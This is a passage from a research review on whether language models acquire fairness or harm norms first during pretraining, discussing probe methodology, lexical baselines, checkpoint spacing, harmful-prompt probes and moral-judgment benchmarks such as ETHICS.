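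The results for the finished OLMo 2 1B show how much can depend on this choice. After more than two trillion tokens of training, the care probe was perfect at 13 of the 16 layers. The fairness probe was perfect at only three and missed one sentence at each of the others, quite possibly the same one every time. Care leads by 98.4 to 94.9 per cent when scores are averaged over layers, but the two tie when only the best layer counts. If the criterion were a perfect score at most layers, the model would count as never having acquired the fairness norm, possibly because of a single awkward test sentence.

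A better comparison would choose one layer in advance or average over all layers. It would also need per-foundation averages for the early checkpoints, which the published table does not include.

### How the choice of sentences can move an onset

The results also depend on the neutral sentence in each pair. The liberty/oppression results were unstable with an earlier version of the dataset. Reblitz-Richardson found that some of the supposedly neutral sentences had moral content, and the instability went away after those sentences were removed.

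The same flaw could easily create an order between fairness and harm. Suppose the neutral partner of "She cheated the woman" were "She repaid the woman". Repaying a debt is also a matter of fairness, so the probe would have to separate bad conduct from good conduct instead of moral content from neutral content, which might only be possible after the model has had more training. A few such pairs among the fairness sentences, with none among the care sentences, could delay fairness by one checkpoint, which is as large as harm's lead at the 80 per cent threshold.

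The final pairs came from a pool of 1,200 that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, generated from handwritten examples. Automatic filters compared the lengths of the two sentences in each pair, removed duplicates and checked that the neutral sentences were neutral. These filters don't ensure that the care and fairness sentences are equally easy. If the care pairs contained more common verbs, care would have an advantage unrelated to norms.

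A comparison with another dataset suggests that the foundations' concept directions depend heavily on the sentences used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson computed the directions in OLMo 2 7B, a larger relative of the 1B model, first from this dataset and then from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of short scenarios that psychologists had tested on survey respondents. The cosine between the two fairness directions was 0.14, and between the two care directions 0.19. Directions for different foundations within the original dataset were more similar than this on average, with a mean cosine of about 0.41 when computed by the same method.

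That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. With only five vignettes per foundation, noise lowers the cosine across datasets, while a neutral baseline shared by all foundations raises the cosine within a dataset. But the figures are low enough that an onset for "fairness" is best understood as an onset for one particular set of sentences about fairness, and another set might give a different onset.

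### How the directions for the six foundations relate during training

Even with more and better sentences, a fairness probe's success would still be ambiguous, because the model could be representing either unfairness or something that all moral violations have in common. Reblitz-Richardson provides evidence on this in the companion paper, which reports the angles between the six foundations' directions at each of the same 37 checkpoints.

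Six directions make 15 pairs, and the measure is the average cosine over those pairs. A simple model shows what it means. Suppose each foundation's direction dᵢ combines a component m that all six share with a component uᵢ of its own, where m and the six uᵢ all have length one and are at right angles to each other:

dᵢ = √c · m + √(1 − c) · uᵢ

The cosine between any two of these directions is then c. A value of 0.34 means the shared component makes up about a third of each direction's squared length.

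| Step | Mean cosine between foundations | Mean accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The directions for the different foundations start out nearly unrelated. They quickly develop a shared component, most of which has formed by step 2,000, when the best care and fairness probes first reach 100 per cent accuracy. After step 5,000, the cosine between the directions falls slowly while accuracy stays flat, so the foundations become somewhat more distinct long after each has become readable.

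These figures average over layers 6 to 15, where the directions are most reliable. In the finished model, retraining a probe on a random resample of its 32 training pairs usually gave a direction with a cosine just above 0.8 to the original. Directions at the earliest checkpoints are probably noisier, and independent noise pushes cosines towards zero, so part of the rise from 0.06 to 0.34 may come from better estimates rather than a growing shared component. An earlier run without a fixed random seed for the probes produced spikes in the cosine at every multiple of 5,000 steps. The spikes disappeared once the seed was fixed, which is a good reason not to read much into small movements in such curves.

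The shared component could make both probes succeed at once. A model at step 2,000 might have learned only that "cheated", "stabbed" and "betrayed" describe bad behavior. A fairness probe would separate "She cheated the woman" from "She greeted the woman" perfectly, and a care probe would do just as well with "She stabbed the woman". The model would appear to have learned both norms at the same time, although it could not yet tell unfairness from injury. The shared component could also make care falsely appear to come first. If the care sentences were more shocking than the fairness sentences, they would stand out more strongly along the shared direction, and the care probe would reach its threshold earlier.

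A control experiment suggests that the shared component is related to morality. Reblitz-Richardson compared the moral foundations with six non-moral concepts. All six were perfectly readable at their best layer, but their mean cosine was only 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral foundations. The low figure depends on pairing each sentence with its own neutral sentence. When Reblitz-Richardson instead contrasted the non-moral concepts with one common pool of neutral sentences, their mean cosine rose to 0.53, which shows that the choice of contrast can create a shared component where none exists.

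This control provides limited evidence about which norm becomes readable first, for two reasons. It covers only the finished model, and the shared component at step 2,000 might be more general than the one at the end of training. Also, moral sentences are usually emotional, but only one of the six control concepts, sentiment, concerns emotion. The shared component could therefore represent emotional charge, which "She cheated the woman" has in common with many sentences about accidents and illness. The author acknowledges this possibility but did not test it.

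A better test of which norm the model learns first would remove the shared component from the activations at each checkpoint and then retrain the care and fairness probes. Each norm's onset would then reflect only what is distinctive about that norm. Training one probe to tell unfair acts from harmful ones would be simpler, but it would show only when the model begins to distinguish them, not which norm it learned first.

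The finished model's geometry is weak evidence against the theory that unfairness is a kind of harm. If the theory were true, one might expect fairness to be closer to care than to any other foundation. In the middle layer that the author examined most closely, fairness was slightly closer to loyalty (0.294) and authority (0.292) than to care (0.264), and in the last layer the gap between loyalty and care was larger (0.347 against 0.246). The evidence is weak because the differences are small and because cheating and betrayal may simply appear in similar stories.

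The foundations do not seem to be the main way a model sorts moral sentences, either. When Reblitz-Richardson let an algorithm group OLMo 2 7B's activations for moral sentences without labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The foundations do not form obvious clusters, though a probe can find a fairness direction if a researcher supplies labelled examples of unfairness.

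The same paper reports an experiment roughly similar to removing the harm direction and checking what happens to fairness. Removing one foundation's direction from OLMo 2 7B disturbed the model's continuations of text about that foundation more than those of text about the others, and the difference grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. One would expect this if the foundations were at least partly independent. But the figures average over all six foundations, so they do not show how removing the harm direction affects fairness, and the paper did not compare these results with removing a random direction.

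### The earlier study of Amber

An older study covered far more of pretraining but measured different things. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed all 360 checkpoints of Amber, a model with seven billion weights, for reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness. They trained a probe for every layer at every checkpoint, or 11,520 probes per property. The study is not a larger test of the two norms, even though it includes fairness and toxicity.

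The fairness data came from StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with continuations that are stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or unrelated. The probe had to pick out the stereotypical ones, for example by distinguishing "The librarian came in. She was quiet and shy" from a version in which the librarian is loud. Success at this task shows that the model represents a common belief about librarians, but not that it represents a norm against treating them unequally, let alone a norm against cheating.

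For toxicity, Qian and colleagues used ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. The toxic statements are mostly implicit, so the probe could not rely on slurs. But they are a poor stand-in for violations of the harm norm, because they do not centre on people injuring others. A contemptuous generalisation about immigrants is at least as much a case of unfairness as of harm. Both datasets are largely about prejudice against groups, so a difference between their results would not show a difference between fairness and harm.

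The curves show no clear order among the five properties, and the authors report none. Accuracy on all five rose early in training and then fluctuated, with the best results in the middle layers. Their accuracy plots run from about 75 to 95 per cent for StereoSet and from about 60 to 80 per cent for ToxiGen. A common threshold of 80 per cent would therefore heavily favour fairness, mainly because the stereotype labels are easier to read at every stage. A better comparison would date each property by when its own curve had completed a set share of its rise, such as half, as Chang and Bergen did for words.

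Amber's checkpoints are also too far apart to show which norm becomes readable first. The first one comes after about 3.5 billion tokens. OLMo 2 1B had seen about that many by step 1,700, when its care and fairness probes were close to their first perfect scores.

Qian and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated the mutual information between a layer's activations and the model's input, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Earlier work on neural networks had led them to expect a rise followed by a fall, but the public checkpoints showed only the fall. They suspected that the rise had ended before the first checkpoint, so they retrained the model from random weights and saved it more often. The rise appeared within the first 3,000 steps. Over the same steps, the activations became more informative about the labels of all five datasets, though less steadily for ToxiGen.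 They did not use these additional checkpoints to compare when the properties emerged, and with these datasets the comparison would have revealed little about the two norms.

Another of their experiments shows that information a probe detects in a checkpoint can affect behaviour. They computed a stereotype direction from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the assistant built from the finished model. AmberChat's accuracy at recognising stereotypes rose from 53.8 to 58.0 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. A toxicity direction computed from the same checkpoint cut the share of toxic output by about half. Both directions existed by the middle of training, but the experiment does not show which came first.

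The study repeated the probing on the first 60 checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model with seven billion weights, and the properties again became readable early.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

No later study seems to have repeated the foundation-by-foundation test on another model's early checkpoints, and none seems to claim outright that fairness comes first. Reblitz-Richardson also probed 20 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, but they are about 74,000 steps apart on average. If that model learns even roughly as fast as OLMo 2 1B, both norms were readable long before the second checkpoint. The companion paper reused the 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B but reported averages over the six foundations instead of separate curves for care and fairness.

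The lack of a replication is surprising, because all the experiments in the original paper took about six hours on a laptop. The dataset has 200 pairs for each foundation, and the original test used 40 of them. A new test could train each probe on 40 pairs and keep 160 for testing, which would meet the requirement of about 150 independent items if the pairs did not repeat the same few verbs. It could also average over many different splits of the data with almost no extra computing time.

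The spacing of the checkpoints is a harder limit. OLMo 2 1B has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and all the changes of interest in the table occur in those two intervals. Pythia would be better for studying the first interval, since its steps are the same size as OLMo's and it has ten checkpoints after step 0, up to and including step 512. Its runs with different random seeds could also show whether the order found in one run holds in others.

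## Do the probes detect norms or only moral words?

A probe can tell "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" by detecting the word "betrayed", even if the model doesn't represent betrayal as wrong. Most of the evidence about when probes can first detect fairness and harm is open to this objection. Better evidence suggests that OLMo 2 1B learns to derive moral meaning from combinations of words within its first 9,000 training steps, but nobody seems to have measured this separately for fairness and harm.

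### How much the words give away

Reblitz-Richardson trained a classifier to test how accurately sentences could be labeled from vocabulary alone, without using the language model. The classifier treated each sentence as a bag of words, a list of its words without their order. It gave each word a weight, counted words that appear in many sentences less, and added up the weights to choose a label. The accuracy of such a classifier on sentence pairs left out of its training is the dataset's lexical floor. If a probe does no better than this floor, its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents more than vocabulary.

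A bag-of-words classifier with no access to the model scores 86 per cent on the 240 pairs behind the table by foundation, which sets the lexical floor. The classifier can use only words that appeared in its training sentences, so the same telltale words must recur from pair to pair. The probes eventually beat this floor, but at step 1,000, the checkpoint that counts as the onset, they averaged only 76 per cent over the 16 layers.

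Results from the fully trained model also suggest that single words are enough to predict most of the labels. In the companion paper, Reblitz-Richardson reports that the care and fairness probes both scored perfectly at the first layer. By then the model has had only one chance to pass information between words.

The 86 per cent figure is a single lower bound for all six foundations, so it doesn't show whether the care or the fairness sentences were easier.

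### Four probes on the same checkpoints

Reblitz-Richardson trained the same kind of probe on three other sets of minimal pairs. One contrasts positive and negative adjectives ("excellent food" and "terrible food"). Another contrasts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences ("She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report"). The third requires a classifier to infer moral valence from context. Each onset is the point at which the average across all layers reaches the 70 per cent threshold.

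| What the probe has to detect | Lexical floor | Onset | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 86% | Step 1,000 | 76% | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | Step 2,000 | 79% | 98% |
| Moral valence from context | 63% | Step 5,000 | 71% | 77% |
| Grammaticality | 59% | Step 6,000 | 72% | 77% |

Moral words have the earliest onset, followed by sentiment, moral valence from context, and grammar. This order exactly matches that of the lexical floors. The more the words give away, the earlier the onset and, roughly, the higher the final accuracy. Four datasets would line up like this by chance one time in 24, so the match doesn't prove that word difficulty sets the order. But a late onset in the table could mean either that the model learned the ability late or that the dataset has few giveaway words.

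A different criterion would move moral words from first place to last. Reblitz-Richardson's method requires the context probe to beat its floor by at least ten points. If the same rule applied to all four probes, the grammar probe would need 69 per cent, which it had reached by step 6,000. The moral-word probe would need 96 per cent. It reached that level only around step 36,000 in one run, and had not reached it by then in another.

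That criterion is no better, because a floor of 86 per cent leaves only 14 points to gain. The datasets differ in difficulty to begin with, and no choice of threshold can correct for that. Likewise, if a set of fairness sentences had a floor of 80 per cent and a set of harm sentences had a floor of 60 per cent, fairness would probably cross any fixed threshold first, even if the model had learned both norms at the same step.

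The curves also differ in shape. The two probes with high floors jumped to near their final accuracy within about 1,000 steps, while the other two climbed over 3,000 to 5,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that a model can pick up a local word statistic quickly but needs longer to learn how words combine. The lower final accuracy of 77 per cent may be a limit of the model or of the method, which averages activations over a sentence and so loses much of the information about word order.

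### Moral valence from context

The context dataset is the main reply to the objection about words. It has 200 hand-written pairs in which the action stays the same and only one or a few mild words change. Reblitz-Richardson barred 47 strongly charged words, such as "murder" and "stole", and required the two sentences in a pair to share at least 60 per cent of their content words. The pairs follow four constructions:

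| What changes | Example | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 64% |
| Target | He gave the last loaf to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 59% |
| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister safe / hurt | 61% |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 57% |

A bag-of-words classifier can still learn that "protect" marks the better sentence, which is why the floors are above 50 per cent. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three of the four constructions and tested them on the remaining one, which shares almost none of the changing words. In the finished OLMo 2 1B, the probes averaged 84.8 per cent on the held-out construction and scored at least 80 per cent on each of the four. The bag-of-words classifier scored 59.8 per cent.

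The ability grew early in training. At step 0, accuracy on the held-out construction was 55 per cent, about what guessing would give. It rose to 67 per cent at step 2,000, 78 per cent at step 5,000 and about 82 per cent by step 9,000, then barely changed through step 36,000. Probes on the middle layers of the network eventually became the most accurate.

This is good evidence that the probes detect more than particular words, but a bag of words is a weak baseline. It treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, whereas a trained model gives words with similar meanings similar activations. A probe trained on "protect" and "humiliate" could learn a direction for pleasant words and apply it to "safe" and "hurt" without combining either word with the rest of the sentence. Sentiment became readable from the activations at step 2,000, the same step at which accuracy on held-out constructions first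 exceeded the bag-of-words baseline.

Pleasantness can't easily explain all of the results, though. In the target pairs, the better sentence often has the sadder word, such as "hungry" rather than "wealthy", or a "shivering child" rather than a "bored heir". A probe that only followed pleasant words should have done badly on those pairs. A stricter baseline would use the model's own vectors for individual words, taken before the model combines them.

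Some of the labels are also debatable. Giving a coat to a bored heir is pointless rather than immoral, and a judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner has still taken a bribe. The phrase "to keep his sister hurt" is awkward, so a probe might detect awkward wording instead of wrong acts.

These pairs mix the moral foundations, so we can't tell from the growth between steps 2,000 and 9,000 whether fairness or harm norms emerge first. The pair about the judge seems to involve fairness and the one about the hurt sister harm, but others fit both or neither. Reblitz-Richardson calls a version divided by foundation a natural next step.

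### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3 7B

Probes for detecting dangerous requests to AI assistants have the same problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones and got over 98 per cent right on test prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually got over 95 per cent. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each malicious prompt, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled between 63 and 92 per cent of these harmless prompts malicious. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 per cent of them, so the original phrasing had caused the errors. Single words also caused errors, with the probes raising false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent of a set of harmless prompts such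 as "How to kill a Python process".

In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026) followed such directions through training. They used 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The first ten were 1,000 steps apart at the start of pretraining, and the last ones came from post-training. The harmful prompts came from seven categories of a public dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For each category and checkpoint, they computed a direction as Yu and colleagues did, by subtracting averages, here taken at layer 15 over about 1,000 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones.

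They scored each direction by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where the researcher puts the cut-off between the two classes.

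On ordinary test prompts, AUROC was close to its maximum at step 0, before any training. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so if "kill" is common in the harmful prompts and rare in the harmless ones, the probe's direction will give a higher score to any test prompt containing that word.

Pace and colleagues tried several ways of removing such cues:

| Test prompts | AUROC early in training |
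|---|---|
| From the same datasets as the training prompts | Near the ceiling at step 0 |
| Same requests, rewritten with different vocabulary | About 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories; still near the ceiling for violence and privacy |
| Malicious and harmless prompts from other datasets | Unexpectedly high at some early checkpoints |
| Malicious prompts against Wang and colleagues' harmless versions with the same sentence structure | Near chance at step 0, then a fairly steady rise |
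| Malicious prompts against the reworded harmless versions | High again at some early checkpoints |

The result for violence on rewritten prompts shows how easily this method could produce a false order of acquisition. A researcher who ran only that test might conclude that the model acquired a harm norm before training began. The language model that rewrote the prompts may have introduced new cues, because its instructions required clinical terms or obscure slang for harmful prompts but formal or technical language for harmless ones.

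The steadily rising curve in the fourth row is the most believable, because matching the sentence structure removed most of the shortcuts. But that test used the same general malicious prompts for every category, so it can't show whether the model learned about discrimination or violence first.

On the ordinary test prompts, all seven categories followed nearly identical trajectories. This is weak evidence that the categories develop together, because curves that start near the ceiling have little room to differ. But the directions also had much the same lengths and shifted at much the same points across categories, and these measures have no ceiling. Even the average activation for harmless prompts moved at the same times. Pace and colleagues conclude that the changes mostly reflect a reorganisation of the whole activation space, not the learning of one category after another.

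The score for a direction separating true from false statements about cities started well below the ceiling and rose during pretraining, so this method does not always produce high scores at step 0. Steering gave later dates than AUROC. When Pace and colleagues added directions from the earliest checkpoints to the finished assistant's activations, the assistant often produced nonsense, and rescaling the directions did not reliably control how often it refused requests. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had a modest, predictable effect. The early failures don't prove that the model lacked a concept of harm at those checkpoints, because its activation space changed so much between then and the finished assistant.

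### Can discrimination stand in for fairness, and violence for harm?

Even a clear difference between discrimination and violence would only partly answer the question about norms, because the categories come from *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset for AI assistants that sorts questions and answers into 14 kinds of harm.

The discrimination category also covers stereotypes and injustice. Its definition includes unequal treatment based on characteristics such as race or age, which is part of a fairness norm. But the instructions to annotators concentrate on prejudiced remarks about groups, and an answer that agrees with such a remark belongs in the category. Cheating, the other half of the fairness norm, falls under "non-violent unethical behavior", together with bullying, pranks and swearing. Fraud and theft fall under financial crime. No single category covers the referee who gives the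 medal to his nephew, and the nearest one also includes many unrelated kinds of behavior.

Violence is a better match for the harm norm because its definition begins with physical harm and threats. But it leaves out emotional hurt and neglect, and includes incitement and help with illegal acts. The annotators' instructions even list encouraging people to join demonstrations.

The form of the data is a problem for both. The annotators judged each question together with its answer, so the same question could count as safe with a careful answer. Pace and colleagues compared prompts, so some of those labelled as discrimination may be innocuous by themselves. The prompts are also mostly requests to an assistant. A model could learn to recognise a request for help with violence without representing a norm against the violence described in a story, or represent the norm without recognising the request.

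Discrimination can therefore stand in for the part of fairness that concerns equal treatment of groups, and violence can stand in for physical harm. A result about these two categories would be a reason to test the norms properly, but it would not replace that test.

### Control tasks, held-out words and paraphrases

Researchers have standard ways to check what a probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a task with meaningless labels. Their real task was to label words by part of speech, using activations from an older language model called ELMo. In the control task, each word got a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They define

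selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe learned the random labels almost as well.

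Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. Part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The order of fairness and harm could reverse too if the words in one set of sentences were easier for the probe to memorise.

A control task doesn't rule out that a probe detects only moral words, though. If a model had learned only that "betrayed", "stabbed" and "cheated" are words for bad behaviour, a probe could still do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which would give it high selectivity.

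Control tasks can also mislead in the other direction. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that replaces the usual classifier with a prompt scored 74.5 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations carry information about which word is present, so success on random labels need not come from the probe's capacity to memorise. This matters for comparisons over training, because word identity may become easier or harder to read as a model develops.

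The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simpler control that gives random labels to whole inputs. Pace and colleagues did something similar 20 times at each checkpoint and got an average AUROC of 0.51, about chance. But the spread between runs grew late in training, and some scored very high or very low by accident, so a single shuffled run would be a poor baseline.

Reblitz-Richardson describes two other controls that address vocabulary directly, but ran neither. The held-out-word test would remove every pair containing "betray" from the probe's training set, then test the probe on those pairs. The paraphrase test would have the probe label reworded versions of its test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson justifies omitting them by arguing that the context dataset is a harder version of the held-out-word test. That argument is reasonable for moral valence in general, but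 not for the separate care and fairness probes.

The companion paper contains the closest thing to a paraphrase test for each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson applied probes trained on short statements to brief stories about moral dilemmas. The care and fairness probes transferred well, while those for authority and loyalty were close to chance. Most of that gap arose because the cut-off between moral and neutral text shifted with the style of writing. In a pairwise comparison, which needs no cut-off, every foundation's probe direction scored the moral text above its neutral partner in over 95 per cent of pairs. The care and fairness directions are therefore not tied to one style, at least in the finished model. They could still depend on shared vocabulary, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated both the statements and the stories.

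### A dataset that would compare the two norms fairly

A fair test needs sentences in which no word gives the answer away and the two norms are equally hard to read. Sets of four sentences can achieve the first of these exactly:

| Norm | Acceptable | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The nurse warmed the freezing child | The nurse cooled the freezing child |
| Harm | The nurse cooled the feverish child | The nurse warmed the feverish child |
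| Fairness | The boss promoted the diligent clerk | The boss demoted the diligent clerk |
| Fairness | The boss demoted the idle clerk | The boss promoted the idle clerk |

Within each norm, every word appears equally often on both sides. Suppose a classifier scores a sentence by adding up a number v for each word, and has to give the acceptable sentence in each row the higher score. The differences in the two harm rows are

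v(warmed) − v(cooled) and v(cooled) − v(warmed)

One is always the negative of the other, so a classifier that gets the first row right must get the second wrong. Its accuracy can't exceed 50 per cent whatever the numbers are, even if they come from the model's own vectors for single words, so pleasant words can't help either. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the verb with the description of the child or the clerk.

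The researcher would also have to match each fairness word with a harm word that is about as common in the pretraining text, so that the words are equally familiar. The researcher should count word combinations too, because "cooled the feverish" may be much more common than "warmed the feverish". A classifier that counts word pairs should also score close to 50 per cent, and equally close for both norms.

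Even when harmful and harmless sentences use the same words, they can differ in how strange the behaviour is. Cooling a freezing child, for example, is both harmful and odd. The dataset therefore needs a third group of sentences that describe sensible or odd behaviour, none of it wrong, such as a tourist wearing either a coat or shorts in either snow or heat. If a probe trained on the harm sentences also separates the odd sentences in this group from the sensible ones, it has probably detected oddness.

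Including cases in which fairness and harm norms conflict would help. Eugenie Shi separated rule-based from consequence-based moral framings this way, using test items for which the two framings predicted opposite labels. Such items would include a deserved demotion that makes a clerk miserable and an undeserved prize that harms nobody. A fairness probe should label the demotion acceptable and the prize unacceptable, and a harm probe should do the reverse.

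The rest of the specification follows from the problems with earlier tests:

- **Size.** Telling an accuracy of 75 per cent from one of 65 takes about 325 independent items per norm, by the formula used earlier for the test by foundation. The four sentences in a set are closely related, so each set should count as one item.
- **Splits.** No content word in the test sentences should appear in the probe's training sentences. The researcher should repeat the test with many different splits.
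- **Paraphrases.** Acceptable sentences and violations need identical rewriting instructions, or the rewriting could create a new cue.
- **Onset.** The threshold, fixed in advance, could be an accuracy that fewer than 5 per cent of probes with shuffled labels reach at the same checkpoint, held for at least two checkpoints in a row.
- **Training runs.** The nine Pythia runs with different random seeds would be enough. If each norm were equally likely to come first in any run, the same norm would lead in all nine about 0.4 per cent of the time, and in at least eight about 4 per cent of the time.

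These fairness sentences concern what people deserve, so equal treatment would need a separate set. Small models may also fail the test. OLMo 2 1B averaged only 77 per cent on the easier context pairs, and the Pythia models with several seeds might never reach the threshold. The fallback would then be the word-level test, with verbs such as "cheated" and "injured" matched for frequency and lexical floor, though it would show when models learn moral words rather than when they learn norms.

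A different method could check the answer without using labelled sentences to find the concept. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) trained sparse crosscoders, networks that extract features from several checkpoints at once and match them up. This let them see when a feature appeared, lasted or vanished, and when it began to affect task performance. Their features were linguistic, such as one for irregular plural nouns. If the method also found features for unfairness and injury, researchers could compare when each began to affect the model's answers, which a probe alone cannot show.

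## When do models begin to judge and act by these norms?

No published study seems to show when, during pretraining, a model starts to judge cases by either norm or act on either. Researchers have tested finished models of different sizes, and a few have tracked gender bias or steering across checkpoints. Nobody appears to have reported separate fairness and harm scores on moral judgment for successive checkpoints. Finished base models do somewhat better on everyday moral questions than on questions about justice. This is only weak evidence against fairness norms coming first, because the everyday questions are only partly about harm, and the task a finished model does better on isn't necessarily the one it learned earlier.

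### Benchmarks that separate fairness from other moral questions

The most widely used benchmark is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It contains more than 130,000 short examples, with separate parts for justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality.

The justice part comes closest to the fairness norm. Its items on desert state what somebody deserves and why, and the model has to classify the claim as reasonable or unreasonable. Its items on impartiality describe how one person usually treats another and give a reason for treating them differently this time. For example, a coach might reasonably leave a player out of the team for missing practice, but not for dyeing her hair.

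ETHICS has no section specifically on harm. In the commonsense section, a narrator describes something they did, and the model predicts whether it was clearly wrong. Many of these acts hurt someone, but others involve trespass or dishonesty. In the well-being section, the model predicts which of two experiences is more pleasant, such as eating a sour apple or a laundry pod. A model can rank these correctly without having a norm against feeding someone a laundry pod.

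The Moral Foundations Vignettes separate the two norms better because each scene breaks the rules of one foundation. Each scene also has an average human rating of its wrongness on a five-point scale. The vignettes in the table appear in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which divides care into physical and emotional harm.

| Test | Example | What the score measures | Chance level |
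|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, justice | My boss should give me a new car because I clean her house every day: reasonable or not? | Share of sets in which all four answers are right | 6.25% |
| ETHICS, commonsense | I fed my neighbour's dog expired meat: clearly wrong or not? | Share of single answers that are right | 50% |
| Vignettes, fairness | A student copies a classmate's answers in a make-up exam: how wrong? | Distance from the average human rating | None |
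| Vignettes, care | A woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture: how wrong? | Distance from the average human rating | None |

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used the vignettes to compare models from several developers with people. For each foundation, it subtracted the average human rating of each vignette from the model's rating, then averaged the differences. The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad.

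An average difference of this kind would be a poor way to tell when a model acquires a norm. Suppose people rate one unfair act 2.6 and another 3.4. A checkpoint that rates every act 3 has an average difference of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between the two. A more informative measure would be when a checkpoint begins to rate unfair or harmful acts as worse than merely odd ones. The vignettes allow this comparison because they include breaches of social convention that are not immoral. Researchers could also use the human ratings to choose fairness and care vignettes that people find equally wrong.

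### Why the scores don't give an order of learning

On the original ETHICS test, models did far worse on justice than on commonsense. Much of that gap comes from the scoring. A set of justice items contains two reasonable and two unreasonable claims, and a model gets credit only if it labels all four correctly. If it labels each item correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right with probability p⁴. Guessing gives 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. The fourth root of a model's score therefore gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on single items:

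| Model | Justice, whole sets | Justice, estimated single items | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (a few examples in the prompt) | 15.2% | 62% | 73.3% |
| BERT-base | 26.0% | 71% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large | 32.7% | 76% | 88.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.7% | 87% | 90.4% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 59.9% | 88% | 85.1% |

ALBERT-xxlarge's 25-point gap becomes a small lead for justice. The estimates are too high if a model tends to miss several items in the same set, but they show how much the scoring matters. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) scored the justice items individually and found that GPT-4 got 96 per cent right.

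The choice of test items can also reverse the order. Hendrycks and colleagues made a harder version of each test by removing items that models could answer from superficial cues. On that version, RoBERTa-large scored 63.4 per cent on commonsense, while its justice score of 38.0 per cent corresponds to about 79 per cent on single items. All the models in the table except GPT-3 were also trained on thousands of labelled ETHICS examples, with more for justice than for commonsense. Their scores measure how well they learned the task after this training, which may differ from what they knew at the end of pretraining.

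The wording of the prompt also affects measured accuracy. In the evaluation of GPT-4, the model was right 95 per cent of the time when asked whether the acts in short commonsense stories were ethically acceptable, but only 78 per cent of the time when asked whether the narrator had done the right thing. Similarly poor wording for one norm could easily make it seem to emerge several checkpoints late.

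A model may score at chance on fairness questions even if it has learned a good deal about fairness. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a model given no examples scored 70.8 per cent on commonsense but only 50.1 per cent on justice. Steering it towards or away from consequentialist reasoning changed the commonsense score, but the justice score stayed at exactly 50.1 per cent at all eleven steering strengths. This would happen if the model gave the same answer to every justice item instead of guessing, perhaps because it could not handle the question format.

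Some evidence also suggests that the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS measure different abilities, rather than the same ability at different levels of difficulty. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained a separate probe on each part in six models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the commonsense probe scored close to chance on justice items but still gave high-confidence answers. The model may represent justice differently from everyday wrongness, but the result could also reflect differences between the questions. Justice items require judging whether an argument is reasonable, while commonsense items require judging whether an act was wrong, and further tests showed that the probes relied partly on the surface form of the questions.

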